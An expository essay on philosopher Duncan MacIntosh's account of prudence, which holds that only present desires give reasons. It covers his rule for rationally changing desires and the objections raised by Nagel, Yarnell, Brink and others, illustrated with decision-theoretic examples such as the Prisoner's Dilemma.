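# Duncan MacIntosh on prudence and the temporal structure of practical reasons

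## Nagel's objection to basing reasons on present desires

In the philosophy of practical reason, prudence means taking one's foreseen future desires or interests into account when choosing what to do now. Most people think of it as good sense, but philosophers disagree about whether reason requires it. Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, holds that knowing she will want something later does not by itself give a person a reason to act now. Her later desire bears on what she should do today only if something she wants today makes it matter.

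MacIntosh, whose fields include decision theory, the theory of action and metaethics (Porchlight Books, *Duncan Macintosh*), defended this answer in two texts. The longer argument is in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* (volume 79, pages 346–365). The chapter "Prudence and the Temporal Structure of Practical Reasons" appeared in 2003 in *Weakness of Will and Practical Irrationality* (pages 230–250), edited by Sarah Stroud and Christine Tappolet for Oxford University Press. Most of that collection concerns akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. Yarnell's review of the book groups MacIntosh's chapter with those that draw lessons from akrasia for general theories of rationality. Both texts argue against the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

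### The desire theory

Suppose an agent knows her situation, the acts open to her, the possible results of each, and how likely those results are. In the 2001 article, MacIntosh takes David Hume to hold that her desires then determine which act is rational for her. If she wants something, it is rational for her to do what she thinks would bring it about, and the desire itself needs no further justification. This is the desire theory, also called the present-aim theory, which holds that an agent's reasons for action are the desires she has when she acts.

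Reasons based on present desires vary between persons and over time. If one colleague wants to speak Italian and another doesn't, only the first has a reason to enrol in an evening Italian course. If she loses interest by March, she loses her reason too. Few people object to the variation between persons, at least where nobody's welfare is at stake. Nagel objects to the variation over time, because it puts a person's own later desires in much the same position as a stranger's. Even if she knows all about them, they give her no reason to act now.

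Most people want their lives to go well in ten years' time, and on the desire theory that present desire gives them a reason to save, study or see a dentist. The hard case is a person who lacks it. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. The hiker knows that a fall could mean disability and a lifetime of cursing this carelessness, but does not care. Unless being more careful would serve some other present desire, the desire theory implies that the hiker has no reason to be more careful.

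Philosophers who base reasons on desires still disagree about such cases. According to Shemmer, most have counted only current desires as basic sources of reasons. In 2011, David Sobel proposed instead that future reasons transfer to the present. MacIntosh bases reasons on current desires, but his account of which desires a rational agent may come to have is more demanding than Hume's.

### Three consequences that Nagel finds absurd

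Nagel made his case in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). According to MacIntosh's 2001 article, Nagel attributes three commitments to the desire theory: a person's desires are her reasons, expecting to have a desire later does not by itself give her a reason to act now, and any desire she has now can be a reason to pursue its object.

His own example is a future holiday in Italy. A traveller will be there in June and will want to speak Italian when she arrives. It is now January and a language course is about to start, but she has no desire to learn Italian or to please her future self. On the desire theory, she has no reason to enrol, even though she can foresee that she will want to speak the language and that by June it will be too late to learn it. The theory therefore implies that a person may have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want.

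The theory also allows the reverse. Suppose the traveller now wants to give a speech in Italian at a dinner in June, but knows that by then she will find the idea mortifying and want to keep quiet. Her present desire gives her a reason to write and rehearse the speech, even though she knows she will have reason not to give it.

In the remaining case she has reason to do something now that she will later have reason to undo. In January she is in a bad mood about travel and wants to cancel her flight, though she foresees that in the spring she will want to book it again at a higher price. According to the desire theory, she has reason to cancel now and will have reason to rebook in the spring, because each act serves the desire she has at the time. She ends up with the same flight but has lost money.

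Nagel also gives an example against the idea that any present desire can provide a reason to act. A man wants to become a policeman on his thirty-fifth birthday. The desire has nothing to do with any reason he expects to have at that age, and he does not believe that it will last. Nagel thinks it would be very strange for the man to act on this desire, and that he should regard it with suspicion, as a kind of nervous symptom, and get rid of it. The example is good because it involves no neglected future desire. It suggests that even present desires get some of their authority from an expectation that they, or some reason for them, will last.

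### Why a present desire need not be the source of a reason

The desire theorist can reply that nobody acts without wanting to, so if the traveller enrols in January, a present desire must have moved her. Nagel accepts that nobody acts without wanting to, but denies that this helps the desire theorist. If the thought of the June trip gets her to sign up, we may say that she wanted to sign up, or that she wanted her holiday to go well, but we say so because the thought moved her. That she had the desire follows logically from her being moved, so the desire need not be a separate thing that moved her.

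Nagel calls such desires "motivated". Hunger simply arises, whereas the traveller desires to enrol because she sees a reason to. So the fact that a desire accompanies every action does not show that every reason is based on a desire.

In the 2001 article, MacIntosh adopts Nagel's vocabulary to locate the disagreement between Hume and Nagel about what justifies a desire. Both hold that people act from desires, and that a desire can make an act rational only if it is motivated, which MacIntosh glosses as justified. Hume holds that having the desire is enough to justify it, while Nagel holds that only reasons that do not depend on the date can do so.

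### Timeless reasons and the future self

A timeless reason, in Nagel's sense, holds for any agent at any time if it holds for one agent at one time. MacIntosh states the view in nearly those terms in the 2003 chapter, as Yarnell quotes it (page 231). Adrian Piper works out what it means for the traveller in *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. If the holiday is a reason to speak Italian in June, it is a reason at all times, including January, even if the traveller has no relevant desire then. It supports speaking the language fluently on arrival, learning it beforehand, and enrolling this week in the beginners' class at the university.

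Reasons at different dates then no longer conflict. In the 2001 article, MacIntosh reads Nagel's timeless reasons as a standard of goodness for states of affairs that is the same for everyone and at every date, and an act is rational only if it aims at what is good. Desires still matter, but indirectly. It may be good that the traveller can talk to people in June partly because she will want to, and anyone has reason to promote what is good, including the traveller in January. She may still have to weigh the cost of the course against the pleasure of the conversations. But the result is the same whenever she weighs them, so she cannot have reason to cancel the flight at one time and reason to book it again later.

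This objection rests on a claim about what a person is. Nagel thinks that someone who counts only her present desires treats her future self as less real than her present one, which is a mistake about the facts, since June will be as much a part of her life as January is. He develops the point by distinguishing tensed from tenseless judgments. He argues that the tensed judgment "I have reason to study now" implies a tenseless judgment that this person has reason to study at that date, which she could make equally well from any point in her life. An agent who makes only tensed judgments has cut herself off from the rest of her life. Piper, citing Nagel, says that such an agent loses any reason to prepare for what is coming, to regret the preparations she neglected, or to repudiate later what she already knows she will want to repudiate. It is doubtful that she could plan at all.

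Nagel's argument is weakest in its step from being the same person to having the same interests. Piper has a good deal of sympathy for Nagel and agrees that reasons are timeless, but observes that people change their minds about centrally important matters without becoming someone else. The traveller is the same person in January and June, but it does not follow that she will care about the same things in June, or that what she will care about then has the same claim on her in January. Piper adds that a timeless reason cannot move someone who has no present thought or expectation of it. Both points weaken Nagel's positive account, but they do not help the desire theory with the evening course, the speech or the flight, because those cases depend only on what the desire theory itself implies.

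### From prudence to altruism

Nagel approaches altruism through prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism*, where the part on prudence begins on page 27 and the part on altruism on page 79. Piper explains that Nagel expects altruistic reasons to take their form from self-interested ones, because nobody can act for another person's interests unless that person already has interests. If a person's own future interests can move her without the help of a present desire, it is no longer mysterious that somebody else's interests might do the same.

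In *Prudence, Identity, and Value*, Das (2003) writes that the present is just one time among others, as oneself is just one individual among others. Recognising the first is supposed to make prudence a requirement of reason, and recognising the second is supposed to do the same for altruism. Piper gives the example of an observer who sees a wasp land on her companion's hamburger. She wants to stop her companion from biting into it and does not first consult her own wishes. On Nagel's account, she has recognised that her companion's interests are as real as her own. In Christine Korsgaard's terms, a person's happiness is good for her, and Nagel's argument requires that it also be good absolutely, so that it makes a claim on everyone.

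In the 2001 article, MacIntosh notes that Nagel does not claim to know in detail what the timeless reasons are. But they must avoid the three absurdities, and the only reasons that do may be those of a universal morality, which all agents could share at all times. If so, Nagel's theory would also rule out egoism, which makes the dispute about January and June more important.

Das reports that Nagel later gave up the claim that the only acceptable reasons are agent-neutral, meaning the same for every person. One can drop that claim and still hold that a single person's reasons do not change with the date, which is all the Italian example requires. MacIntosh's chapter and article challenge the 1970 position, in which reasons are both timeless and impersonal, but only the timelessness matters for prudence.

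### What makes a prudence problem

Nagel's argument is a reductio: it tries to refute the desire theory by drawing absurd conclusions from it. Odd-sounding results alone won't do that, since a defender can always shrug and accept them. In the 2001 article (page 347) MacIntosh therefore spells out when a theory of reasons faces what he calls a prudence problem. It does so just if all of the following hold:

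- a person's current reasons and the reasons she foresees having can conflict;
- the theory would call neither of them irrational;
- rationality requires her to make some accommodation now to the future reasons;
- the theory either implies, absurdly, that she need not make one, or implies that she should but cannot determine which.

The cancelled flight seems to meet every condition. The traveller's January desire to stay at home conflicts with the desire to go that she expects to have in the spring. On the simple desire theory, no desire is open to criticism, so neither of hers is. The theory implies that she need not give her later desire any weight now, whereas Nagel holds that she must.

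The last condition has two branches because counting foreseen desires alongside present ones would not by itself repair the desire theory. That change would only move the traveller from one branch to the other. She would have a reason to cancel and a reason not to, but no advice about what to do unless the amended theory also included a way to weigh them.

A defender of the desire theory has to show that at least one of the conditions always fails. Flatly denying that rationality requires any accommodation would not persuade Nagel, who starts from the premise that imprudence is irrational, so the denial needs an argument. MacIntosh offers one in the 2001 article, based on a rule for when a rational agent may replace her desires. The rule is meant to limit how far her present and future desires can conflict and to ensure that she never has to answer to both at once. He also turns Nagel's accusation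 back on him, saying that to demand more prudence than a person's present desires support would disrespect both her present and her future reasons, each of which should govern in its own time.

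## When a rational agent may or must change desires

The traveller's two wishes about her flight are a problem for the desire theory only if she can rationally hold first one and then the other. On the simple version of the theory she can, because any desire may follow any other. In the 2001 article, MacIntosh argues that a desire theorist need not accept this. On his view, what a person wants now limits what she can rationally come to want later, and wanting something sometimes even requires her to stop wanting it. He calls his account the rational kinematics of values, where "values" means desires or preferences, understood as a person's ranking of possible states of the world.

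### What desires must be like to settle a choice

The account starts from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose given what one wants and believes. Desires can determine which act is best only if they are in a certain kind of order. When the agent knows what each act will lead to, the order needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** she ranks all the states of affairs that her acts could produce. If she has never compared Rome with Lisbon, her desires can't tell her which ticket to buy.
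- **Transitivity:** if she prefers Rome to Lisbon and Lisbon to Oslo, she also prefers Rome to Oslo.
- **Acyclicity:** her preferences don't run in a circle. She does not prefer Rome to Lisbon and also Lisbon to Rome.

Two more conditions apply when her acts only make results more or less likely:

- **Monotonicity:** her attitude to a risk depends only on how she values the possible results. If she also liked risk for its own sake, she would have two measures of the same act, and they could disagree. (MacIntosh later extends this condition in his case against timeless reasons.)
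- **Continuity:** if she prefers Rome to Lisbon and Lisbon to Oslo, there is some lottery between Rome and Oslo that she finds exactly as good as Lisbon for certain.

Continuity makes it possible to put numbers on the ranking. Let Rome have a utility of 1 and Oslo a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Lisbon for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of Rome and a 30 per cent chance of Oslo, Lisbon has a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of an act is then the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability given the act, all added together:

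EU(act) = Σ p(result | act) × u(result)

A standby ticket that is equally likely to take her to Rome or Oslo has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should buy the ticket to Lisbon. MacIntosh uses "maximising on one's values" to mean choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

These are conditions for judging someone's acts by how well they serve her desires, and MacIntosh allows that we may be able to judge her acts this way only to the extent that her desires meet the conditions. He does not say that people are irrational unless their desires meet them.

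### The rule for keeping and replacing desires

Wanting something usually helps bring it about, because people try to get what they want. But other people may notice the desire and react in ways that can make it harder to satisfy. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, mentions a teenager who wants acceptance and learns that he will get it only if he stops depending on other people's approval. The 2001 article calls such a value "self-effacing", meaning that giving it up is the best way to achieve its aim.

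MacIntosh therefore tests desires in the same way as acts. The rule in the 2001 article comes to this:

1. Take the agent's present values as the measure.
2. Estimate how well she can expect to achieve their aims if she keeps them. Count both what the values will lead her to do and how other people will respond to her having them.
3. Estimate the same thing for replacing them.
4. If keeping them does better, she must keep them. If replacing them does better, she must replace them. If it makes no difference, she may do either.
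5. After a change, use the new values as the measure, both for her acts and for any further change.

Someone who has no values yet may acquire any.

Most philosophers accept that one desire can lead to another. Someone who wants to go to graduate school comes to want good grades, because good grades will get her in. MacIntosh's proposal, as he explains in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), is that a person can also have reason to want something because wanting it will get her something else she already wants, even if she doesn't believe the new thing is useful. According to the 1992 paper, she comes to want it for its own sake, although her reason for coming to want it was instrumental.

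The measure in step 1 stays the same even if she will be unhappy with the result. In the 1993 paper, one person has many marbles and another has none but wants as many as possible. The owner is tired of guarding the marbles and offers the other man five if he comes to want exactly five. He gets none if he refuses, so he should change what he wants. In a harsher version, he gets the five only if he comes to hate marbles, and the owner will then force them on him. MacIntosh says that he should still accept, because five marbles are better than none by the desire he has when he chooses.

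This sounds perverse if the point of satisfying a desire is to enjoy the result. MacIntosh replies that a rational agent aims to make what she now wants more likely, whether or not she will still want it when it comes. Otherwise it would be irrational to buy life insurance, since the policyholder will want nothing by the time her family gets the money. The example shows that we can sensibly pursue aims we will no longer hold when they are achieved. It is less convincing as a defence of the harsher bargain, because a dead policyholder doesn't suffer from the payout, whereas the man who hates marbles has to live with them.

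MacIntosh also answers the objection that the man who gets the marbles is no longer the one who wanted them. He argues that people stay the same people when they change their beliefs in response to new evidence, and that the same is true when they change a desire because their earlier desires give them reason to. A forced change, such as brainwashing with chemicals, might be different.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma

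Police hold two burglars, Moira and Keith, in separate rooms. They have agreed to say nothing. Each can keep to the agreement or confess, with these results:

| | Keith stays silent | Keith confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Moira stays silent** | 2 years each | Moira 10 years, Keith goes free |
| **Moira confesses** | Moira goes free, Keith 10 years | 6 years each |

Moira wants only to spend as little time in prison as possible, and she minds every year equally. If Keith stays silent, confessing saves her two years. If he confesses, it saves her four. So she should confess whatever he does. Keith can reason the same way, and if both confess, they get six years each, when they would have got two each by staying silent.

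Now suppose that each of them can tell what the other wants, and that Keith will stay silent only if Moira has come to prefer keeping agreements to shortening her sentence. If she goes on wanting only a short sentence, they will both confess and she will serve six years. If she comes to care more about keeping the agreement, they will both stay silent and she will serve two years. So, given that she now wants only a short sentence, she should come to care more about keeping the agreement.

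Keith does not have to be a perfect judge of character. Suppose he reads her correctly nine times in ten. If she keeps her old desire, she can expect 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4 years. If she replaces it, she can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 years. With these prison terms, replacing it is better as long as he is right more than about 71 per cent of the time.

Once Keith has stayed silent, Moira could go free by confessing. Her old desire would have given her a reason to do so, but she now cares more about keeping the agreement, so she says nothing. She acted on her old desire when she gave it up, and she acts on her new one now, so both times she does what she wants to do.

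The new desire has to be fairly specific. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) considers two people who simply come to like joint cooperation best. For example, joint silence might have a utility of 40, confessing while the other stays silent 30, joint confession 20, and staying silent alone 10. If they choose in secret and each thinks the other equally likely to stay silent or confess, both options have an expected utility of 25, so neither person has a reason to stay silent. Each must instead come to value cooperating with the right kind of partner. The agent in this paper still prefers to take advantage of anyone who would cooperate unconditionally, because her original aim does not require her to become more moral than that.

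She should also change her desires no more than she has to. The 1992 paper makes this point with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will get a million dollars tonight if she intends by then to drink a poison tomorrow that will make her sick for a while. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money. On MacIntosh's account, she should come to want to drink the poison, but she should go on avoiding all nausea except the kind she had to intend to get the money.

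### From Gauthier's dispositions to MacIntosh's preferences

MacIntosh took this problem from David Gauthier, who tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people have reason to be moral even if they care only about their own aims. In Gauthier's solution, Moira keeps her desires but should acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who have it, since this will get them to cooperate with her. She should then act on it even though confessing would serve her desires better. In a note to the 2001 article, MacIntosh says that he uses decision theory to study when to change one's preferences, whereas Gauthier used it to study when to change one's dispositions to choose. The idea goes back to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, from the late 1980s.

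In the 1991 paper, MacIntosh argues that a change of disposition is not enough. After Keith has chosen, Moira's disposition can no longer influence him and can only keep her in prison two years longer. If she was right to acquire it because it served her desires, she is now right to drop it for the same reason. If she can drop it, she will, and Keith will foresee this and confess. If she can't, she will stay silent, but only because something in her compels her to. So her cooperation is either irrational or not really a choice.

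Mintoff (2000), in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, answers that people can restrain themselves both rationally and voluntarily, given the right account of rational intention. Mintoff and MacIntosh disagree about whether deciding to do something can give a person a reason that does not depend on what she now wants. MacIntosh had already denied this in 1991, arguing that someone who keeps to a plan while preferring, all things considered, to break it is clearly irrational. If Mintoff is right, MacIntosh's rule can stand, but people will have fewer occasions to change their desires. For example, Moira could go on wanting only a short sentence if a firm intention were enough for Keith.

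According to MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (*Ethics*, 2013), Gauthier revised his theory in 1994 to allow a commitment only if the agent expects to be better off making it and carrying it out than not making it. Moira may then assure Keith that she will cooperate, but nobody may make threats that would be ruinous to carry out, as in nuclear deterrence. MacIntosh objects that both versions face what he calls the reversion problem. As long as Moira keeps her original desires, they will give her reason to go back on her commitment once it has served its purpose. He therefore evaluates her aim first, and then judges her intentions and acts by whether they serve an aim that is rational for her to have.

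The 2001 article leaves open how someone comes to want something just because wanting it would be useful, and assumes only that a rational person's values respond to reasons. In the 2013 article MacIntosh suggests that a fully rational person's desires would change automatically, as beliefs do in response to new evidence, and that other people might need a hypnotist or a pill. The comparison with belief is not very good, because evidence of rain bears on whether it is raining, while Keith's condition shows only that it would be useful for Moira to value keeping agreements. The 1992 paper accepts that believing something for money would be irrational, but replies that beliefs have to fit the evidence, while basic desires have no similar standard to violate. Followers of Hume will find this reply more convincing than Nagel would.

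### Wanting children as a reason to stay careful

In all these cases, changing a desire helps the agent because other people react to what she desires. MacIntosh thinks this is the only way such a change can help a fully rational agent. If a desire affects only her own acts, keeping it will make her pursue its aim, so she should keep it.

In the 2001 article, MacIntosh discusses a counterexample from the philosopher David Schmidtz. Someone wants only to stay alive. Pursuing this one goal makes him bored and careless, and so more likely to be killed by a predator. He then comes to want to raise children, and since he has to be alive to do that, he takes better care of himself. This desire is new, because he might some day give his life for his children, but it still serves his old desire by changing how he behaves.

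MacIntosh replies that a fully rational person who wants above all to live already has all the motivation he needs. Boredom and carelessness about what he wants most are failures of rationality, and wanting children is a way of coping with them. MacIntosh admits that Schmidtz describes people well as they are. MacIntosh also assumes, without arguing for it at length, that boredom can be irrational in a way that exhaustion can't.

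The example doesn't refute the rule, which also implies that the careless man should want children if that would improve his chances. But the example shows that the rule is less restrictive for ordinary people. Most of us get bored, and many of us do better at one thing because we also care about another, so we may have reason to change our desires much more often than a fully rational agent would.

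### Whether an old desire can justify a new one

MacIntosh holds that a value can justify something only while someone has it. In the 2001 article, he raises a difficulty that this creates. Moira's desire for a short sentence can justify her in trying to acquire a new desire. But as soon as she succeeds, the old desire is gone, so it can't justify her in having the new one.

MacIntosh answers that the new desire now provides the justification. At each moment when Moira prefers keeping agreements, that preference makes her more likely to keep them, so having it is justified by its own standard. This remains true until something makes the new preference self-effacing too.

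But almost any desire could pass this test. If a blow to the head made Moira want to collect bottle tops, that desire would also make her more likely to collect them. To explain why her new preference is rational in a way that the craving for bottle tops isn't, MacIntosh has to look at how she acquired each. He does so when he says that a person's preferences are permissible only if they descend from her first ones through changes that were not anti-maximising, meaning that they did not set back the aims she had at the time. But then whether a desire is permissible depends on values that she no longer has and that, on his own view, no longer justify anything.

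### Adult desires and the desires of early childhood

If whether a later desire is permissible depends on earlier ones, a person's first desires need separate treatment. In a note to the 2003 chapter (page 239, note 12), which Yarnell quotes, MacIntosh counts a person's first set of values as permissible because she had no earlier values for them to set back. A later value is permissible as long as forming it was not anti-maximising on the values she held just before.

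Yarnell finds it "hopelessly implausible" that what is rational for an adult ultimately depends on what she wanted at the start of her life. Yarnell wants to go to symphony concerts and to understand Kant's moral theory better, and doubts that these desires have the right connection to anything a person wants at age four or five.

Kavka had raised a related worry about the 1992 paper. If each preference is justified only by the way it serves an earlier one, it is hard to see why any of them should matter to us. MacIntosh replied that to have a basic preference is already to care about its object, and that nobody needs a further reason for caring. First preferences are not rational when we acquire them, but we can still criticise them if having different ones would serve them better. This explains how a chain of desires can begin without a justification, but it doesn't answer Yarnell's complaint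 that the first desires have too much influence on the later ones.

The best reply to Yarnell is that the rule requires only that forming a new desire not set back what the person wanted at the time. An adult desire need not resemble a childhood desire or be a means to satisfying it. And when nothing can help or harm an old aim any longer, she may replace it with whatever she likes. MacIntosh's example in the 2001 article is someone who loves collecting peaches until peaches become extinct and his own rot away. He is then free to want to be a philosopher. In the same way, a child whose greatest wish is to keep her hamster alive is free to care about Kant, or anything else, after it dies.

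This freedom covers many childhood wishes, such as those about a hamster that has since died or a treehouse the child has outgrown. It doesn't cover wishes that can still be fulfilled. Suppose a girl of five wants above all never to leave her village, a wish she could still fulfil at twenty or forty. If she comes to want to study abroad, she will probably leave, so forming that desire is anti-maximising on the old one. The rule forbids the change unless it served her earlier wish in some other way. Even an interest in concerts can be a problem if it takes time or money away from something she has wanted since childhood and could still get.

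MacIntosh's 2013 article offers another way for adult values to grow out of childish ones. He describes children as having the aims of "tiny, selfish gorillas". They want food, love and approval, but they depend on adults who can see what they are like and will not trust them with treats until they care about fairness for its own sake. So a child is in much the same position as Moira, and the child's selfish aims give her reason to acquire unselfish ones. This could explain how a decent adult's moral values develop from very different desires. It is less helpful in explaining an interest in Kant or concerts, since few parents make their trust depend on such interests.

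The two texts also differ on how long a mistake affects later preferences. Under the 2001 wording, every permissible preference must descend from the first ones through permissible changes, so if the girl gave up her village for no good reason at nine, every preference that grew out of that change would be suspect. The 2003 note compares new values only with those she held just before, so her next change could be permissible despite the earlier mistake. The chapter's version is therefore easier to defend against Yarnell, although it still allows a wish she formed at five to rule out a better one at six.

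## Whether future desires give reasons now

The rule for changing values limits what a rational agent can come to want, but she may still want different things at different times, as Moira does. To answer Nagel, MacIntosh has to show that such an agent is never subject to two conflicting values at once. In the 2001 article he goes through six ways a later value can follow an earlier one.

### Six ways a later value can follow an earlier one

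Sometimes nothing changes. Someone who would rather collect peaches than rocks today, and will feel the same next year, has nothing to reconcile.

A person may also come to value something as a means to what she already wants. In MacIntosh's example, he wants on Friday to be in Montreal on Monday, and he must board a plane on Monday to get there. He will want to board when Monday comes, but he doesn't need to want this or act on it on Friday. The later desire matters only because boarding will serve the earlier one, so the two can't compete.

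Someone who wants peaches may learn that peaches are a fruit and conclude that he wants a kind of fruit. What he now values follows from what he valued before, and he may not have changed his values at all.

The collector who turns to philosophy after peaches die out faces no conflict either, because his old value no longer gives him a reason to do anything. But suppose he learns a year ahead that a blight will wipe out peaches. He can foresee that he will want an education and that saving now would help pay for it. On MacIntosh's account, he has no reason to save while he still wants only peaches, unless the money would help him get them.

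Moira's case is harder because her old and new desires favor opposite acts once Keith has stayed silent. MacIntosh answers that each desire should guide her choices only while she has it. He argues that telling her to keep serving the old desire disrespects both, because it means telling her not to make the change that the old desire justified and not to act on a new desire that she was right to form.

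That answer works because the old desire recommended the change. In the last case, no earlier desire recommends the change. Growing up may replace one of a person's values with an incompatible one, whatever she does. By her present value this is a loss, since she will stop pursuing its aim. But MacIntosh calls the new value non-rational rather than irrational, because she can't be obliged to avoid what she can't avoid. She should serve the old value while she has it and the new one once she acquires it.

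In the abstract, MacIntosh writes as if a rational agent's aims conflict over time only where she had instrumental reason to change her desires. Forced changes of desire are an exception, and his argument is weakest there. Moira's old desire explains why it should give way to the new one, but when a change is forced, all he can say is that a value gives reasons only while someone holds it, which is what Nagel denies.

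### No general duty of prudence

In the 2003 chapter, MacIntosh concludes that "only one's present aims can directly be one's reasons", in a passage that Yarnell quotes (page 232). On this view, a person who has no present aim of advancing her future aims would be irrational to act for their sake. So there is no general duty of prudence, and putting a future desire ahead of what she wants now can be a mistake.

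The 1993 paper gives a separate argument against choosing by present and foreseen preferences together. MacIntosh imagines that he wants to spend all his money on films, but that at fifty he will wish he had saved it and bought a house. He can't have both. If he counted both preferences, he would have to choose as if he preferred films to a house and also a house to films, and nobody can maximise on a ranking like that.

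MacIntosh also considers a weaker duty, which would require prudence only when it doesn't conflict with present preferences. He asks why it should matter to him now that he will later get something he doesn't now care about. Saying that he will get utility from it doesn't answer the question, because he may not care about utility now.

The argument about films and houses shows that he can't follow both rankings in full, but he might still be able to combine them. A couple who disagree about where to live face the same problem, and they can solve it by giving some weight to what each wants.

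### How a foreseen desire can still matter

People often have reason to prepare for what they will want, even without a general duty to do so. The 2001 article describes three ways this can happen.

A person may now want her future desire to be satisfied. If she expects to crave a drug and wants that craving to be met, she has reason to get the drug now. Many people have a more general wish that their lives go well later, which gives them reason to provide for many desires they don't yet have.

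Second, satisfying the future desire may be a means to something she wants now. A writer who plans to work this evening isn't hungry yet, but she knows she will have to eat before she can write, so she has reason to buy food this afternoon.

Third, the future desire may change her chances of getting what she wants now. In MacIntosh's example, which he credits to Schmidtz, someone most wants a career that demands high commitment. Her second choice is one that demands moderate commitment, and her third is a series of temporary jobs. She foresees that she will be overcome by a desire to have children, which would probably ruin a demanding career.

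Suppose success in the demanding career has a utility of 1 for her, and success in the moderate one has a utility of 0.6. If she fails in either, she will end up in temporary jobs, with a utility of 0. The desire for children would reduce her chance of success in the demanding career from 0.8 to 0.3, but her chance in the moderate one would stay at 0.9.

| | Without the desire for children | With the desire for children |
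|---|---|---|
| **Demanding career** | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| **Moderate career** | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

If she is sure that the desire will come, she should train for the moderate career. If she is unsure, she should do so as long as she thinks the desire is more than 52 per cent likely.

This calculation gives no value to having children. MacIntosh compares the coming desire to a force of nature that she must work with or around. Her choice happens to make room for a family, but preventing the desire would serve her present aims better if she could do it easily, because her chance in the demanding career would return to 0.8.

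The same reasoning makes the case of the traveller's cancelled flight less absurd. If she will only book again in the spring, cancelling will cost her money without keeping her at home, so she should keep the booking if she now cares about money. But this reasoning doesn't give her a reason to take the Italian course, because in January she wants nothing that speaking Italian in June would help her get.

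Shemmer also bases reasons on present desires, but thinks the usual versions of this view don't fully match how people deliberate. For example, a smoker may think she should look after her future health even though her desire to smoke is stronger than any present desire about her health. Shemmer suggests that some concerns work like a constitution. A person can have present reasons to protect a policy of caring about her future, and certain other desires then don't count against that policy, even when she reconsiders it. This would let a desire theorist defend more prudence than MacIntosh does, though not for everyone on every occasion.

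### Puberty and other changes nobody chooses

The 2003 chapter discusses puberty as a forced change. In a note that Yarnell quotes (page 240, note 14), MacIntosh says that acquiring sexual desires is anti-maximising given the preferences a child already has, so reason doesn't recommend it. But children can't prevent it, so reason doesn't forbid it either. The new desires are "merely non-rational", and a person who has acquired them must act on them.

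Yarnell doubts that "ought implies can" applies to rationality. We call compulsive people irrational even though they can't help what they do. MacIntosh himself says that boredom can be irrational, and adds that he doesn't mean anyone chooses to be bored, which makes this objection harder to resist. If a state that nobody chooses can be irrational, he needs to say more about why an unchosen desire can't be.

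Yarnell also points out that the principle would excuse only having the desire. A teenager may be unable to avoid wanting sex, but can still avoid pursuing it. The chapter seems inconsistent on this point. According to Yarnell, MacIntosh recommends on page 239 that people resist acting on non-rational desires when they can, because this would maximise on the value it is rational for them to hold. Yet in the note on the next page, MacIntosh tells them to advance their new preferences.

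MacIntosh had left this question open in his 2001 article. He says in the main text that a person should act on the values she now has, but suggests in a note that perhaps she should act on the last value she held rationally, if she still can. He asks what this would mean for the desires that normally come with growing up, and calls it a big issue.

Both answers have problems. If Moira should act on her last rational value, then a teenager should keep living by childhood aims, and so should an adult whose later desires all grew out of puberty. If she should act on whatever she now wants, it no longer matters whether she acquired a desire rationally, so a craving for bottle tops caused by a blow to the head would give her reasons as good as any others.

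Yarnell's remaining objection is that MacIntosh's view seems to imply that we should prevent sexual desire if we could do so without getting in the way of our other desires. MacIntosh can't easily deny this. In another note to the 2001 article, he considers a value that someone will lose unless she reinforces it, and says that she should reinforce it. He even thinks that she is irrational if she needs to, since a fully rational person would keep the value automatically.

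A child might already want to marry some day, or to be like an older sister, and sexual desire might help with either aim. But a child who has no such wish, and whose present aims sexual desire would set back, should take a harmless pill to prevent it. Few people would accept this conclusion, which follows directly from the rule that a person should keep a value when keeping it best serves its aim.

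Yarnell would instead base a person's reasons on what she would value if she were fully informed and reflected rationally. Being fully informed includes having been exposed, without manipulation, to possible sources of satisfaction. Yarnell believes this view could make prudence a duty and allow for normal adult desires without making reasons timeless.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

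In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) defends the traditional view that a prudent person should be equally concerned about all parts of her life. On this view, the timing of a benefit should matter only if it affects how good or how likely the benefit is.

Brink's main argument is about compensation. Someone who puts up with an unpleasant visit to the dentist today benefits later, so the person who makes the sacrifice also gains from it. If she made the sacrifice for a stranger, she would get nothing back unless the stranger returned the favour. Brink therefore thinks a person can have reason to make sacrifices for her own future without having the same reason to make them for other people.

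The argument is most convincing when a person will go on wanting the same things. Nagel himself was unsure what prudence requires of someone who expects to adopt principles that she now finds pernicious. Derek Parfit gives the example of a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind.

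On MacIntosh's theory, the nobleman is right to do this if he now wants most to give the land away. His later wish to keep it is an obstacle he can plan around. Brink replies that the young socialist and the older landowner are the same person, and that being true to himself means being true to all his reasonable ideals, including future ones. Brink had already argued in *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) that authenticity supports equal concern for all times.

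Brink doesn't think that people should always split the difference between their present and future ideals. What they should do depends on the case:

- They can often avoid the conflict. A young radical is unlikely to become a complacent landowner whatever he does, so if his ideals are worthwhile, he can make choices that help him keep them.
- If a change is unavoidable and the later ideals are better, he has reason to follow those, even if he can't yet see that they are better.
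- If both sets of ideals are worthless, he should find other ideals.
- If both are about equally good, he should look for a way to achieve substantial success in each. An athlete might limit her training so that she can have another profession later. If no such compromise is possible, she can settle for modest success in both or choose between them by a method that gives each an equal chance, such as tossing a coin.

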